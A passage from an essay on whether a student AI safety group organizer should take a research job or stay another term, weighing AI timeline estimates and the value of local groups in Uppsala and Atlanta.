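The answer also depends on how likely it is that human research will stop mattering before the successor's recruits can start. The gain from staying falls in proportion to that chance, and once the chance exceeds 31%, the organizer should take the job. An organizer who trusts Lifland and colleagues would probably leave, while one who shares Ord's view would stay.

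However, human work may still matter after AI can do most research. *Timelines to what?* suggests planning around when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and how much one person could influence them. It considers a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective each year afterwards, using a rough estimate that 15% of the important decisions will come before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and the rest later. The degree is worthwhile on those figures, but not once the post gives three times as much weight to the period before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem.

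On the same weights, a year of research in 2027 or 2028 is worth about 3.6 times as much as one in 2029–32. By delaying six months, the organizer would then lose the equivalent of 1.8 of those later years. The gain would also rise if some recruits started in mid-2028, but only to about 1.0 later years, so the organizer should leave. According to the post, its weights may be completely wrong.

An organizer can often avoid choosing between a job and another term by starting the handover earlier. If a deputy already runs half the group, the group loses little when the organizer takes the job. The short-timelines guide also suggests activities that help with the organizer's own research, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway.

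### What a city loses

The calculation changes if we count only the effects on one city. An organizer from Uppsala who takes a job in London will leave whether the move is in January or July, and a delay to their research does not harm Uppsala. The city is better off if the organizer stays for the extra term whenever this improves the group's chance of survival.

Georgia Tech's group is the largest AI safety organisation in Atlanta, and a count of careers would miss much of what it does. Its talks in spring 2026 had a median in-person audience of about 45. In autumn 2025, 67 of the 244 applicants for its courses were not students. Its organizers met about eight new professors one-to-one, and at least six faculty members have promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. If all the organizers left for jobs in California, the group's career record would look excellent, but Atlanta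 would lose the talks and courses, though the professors could still build the research centre.

A small European city such as Uppsala has fewer alternatives once its only listed group has lapsed. A country may also need people who can explain AI risks to its politicians and journalists in their language, which is harder for a researcher who has moved abroad.

Local capacity also has some value to the field, especially if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. Ord lists training students and building communities among the projects that can bring large benefits after several years. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

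Kairos now wants to fund regional organizers who would each support several university groups. A regional organizer could train a successor after a group's old leader moves away, so the leader would not have to delay a research job. It is not yet clear whether any of the regional organizers will work in continental Europe.
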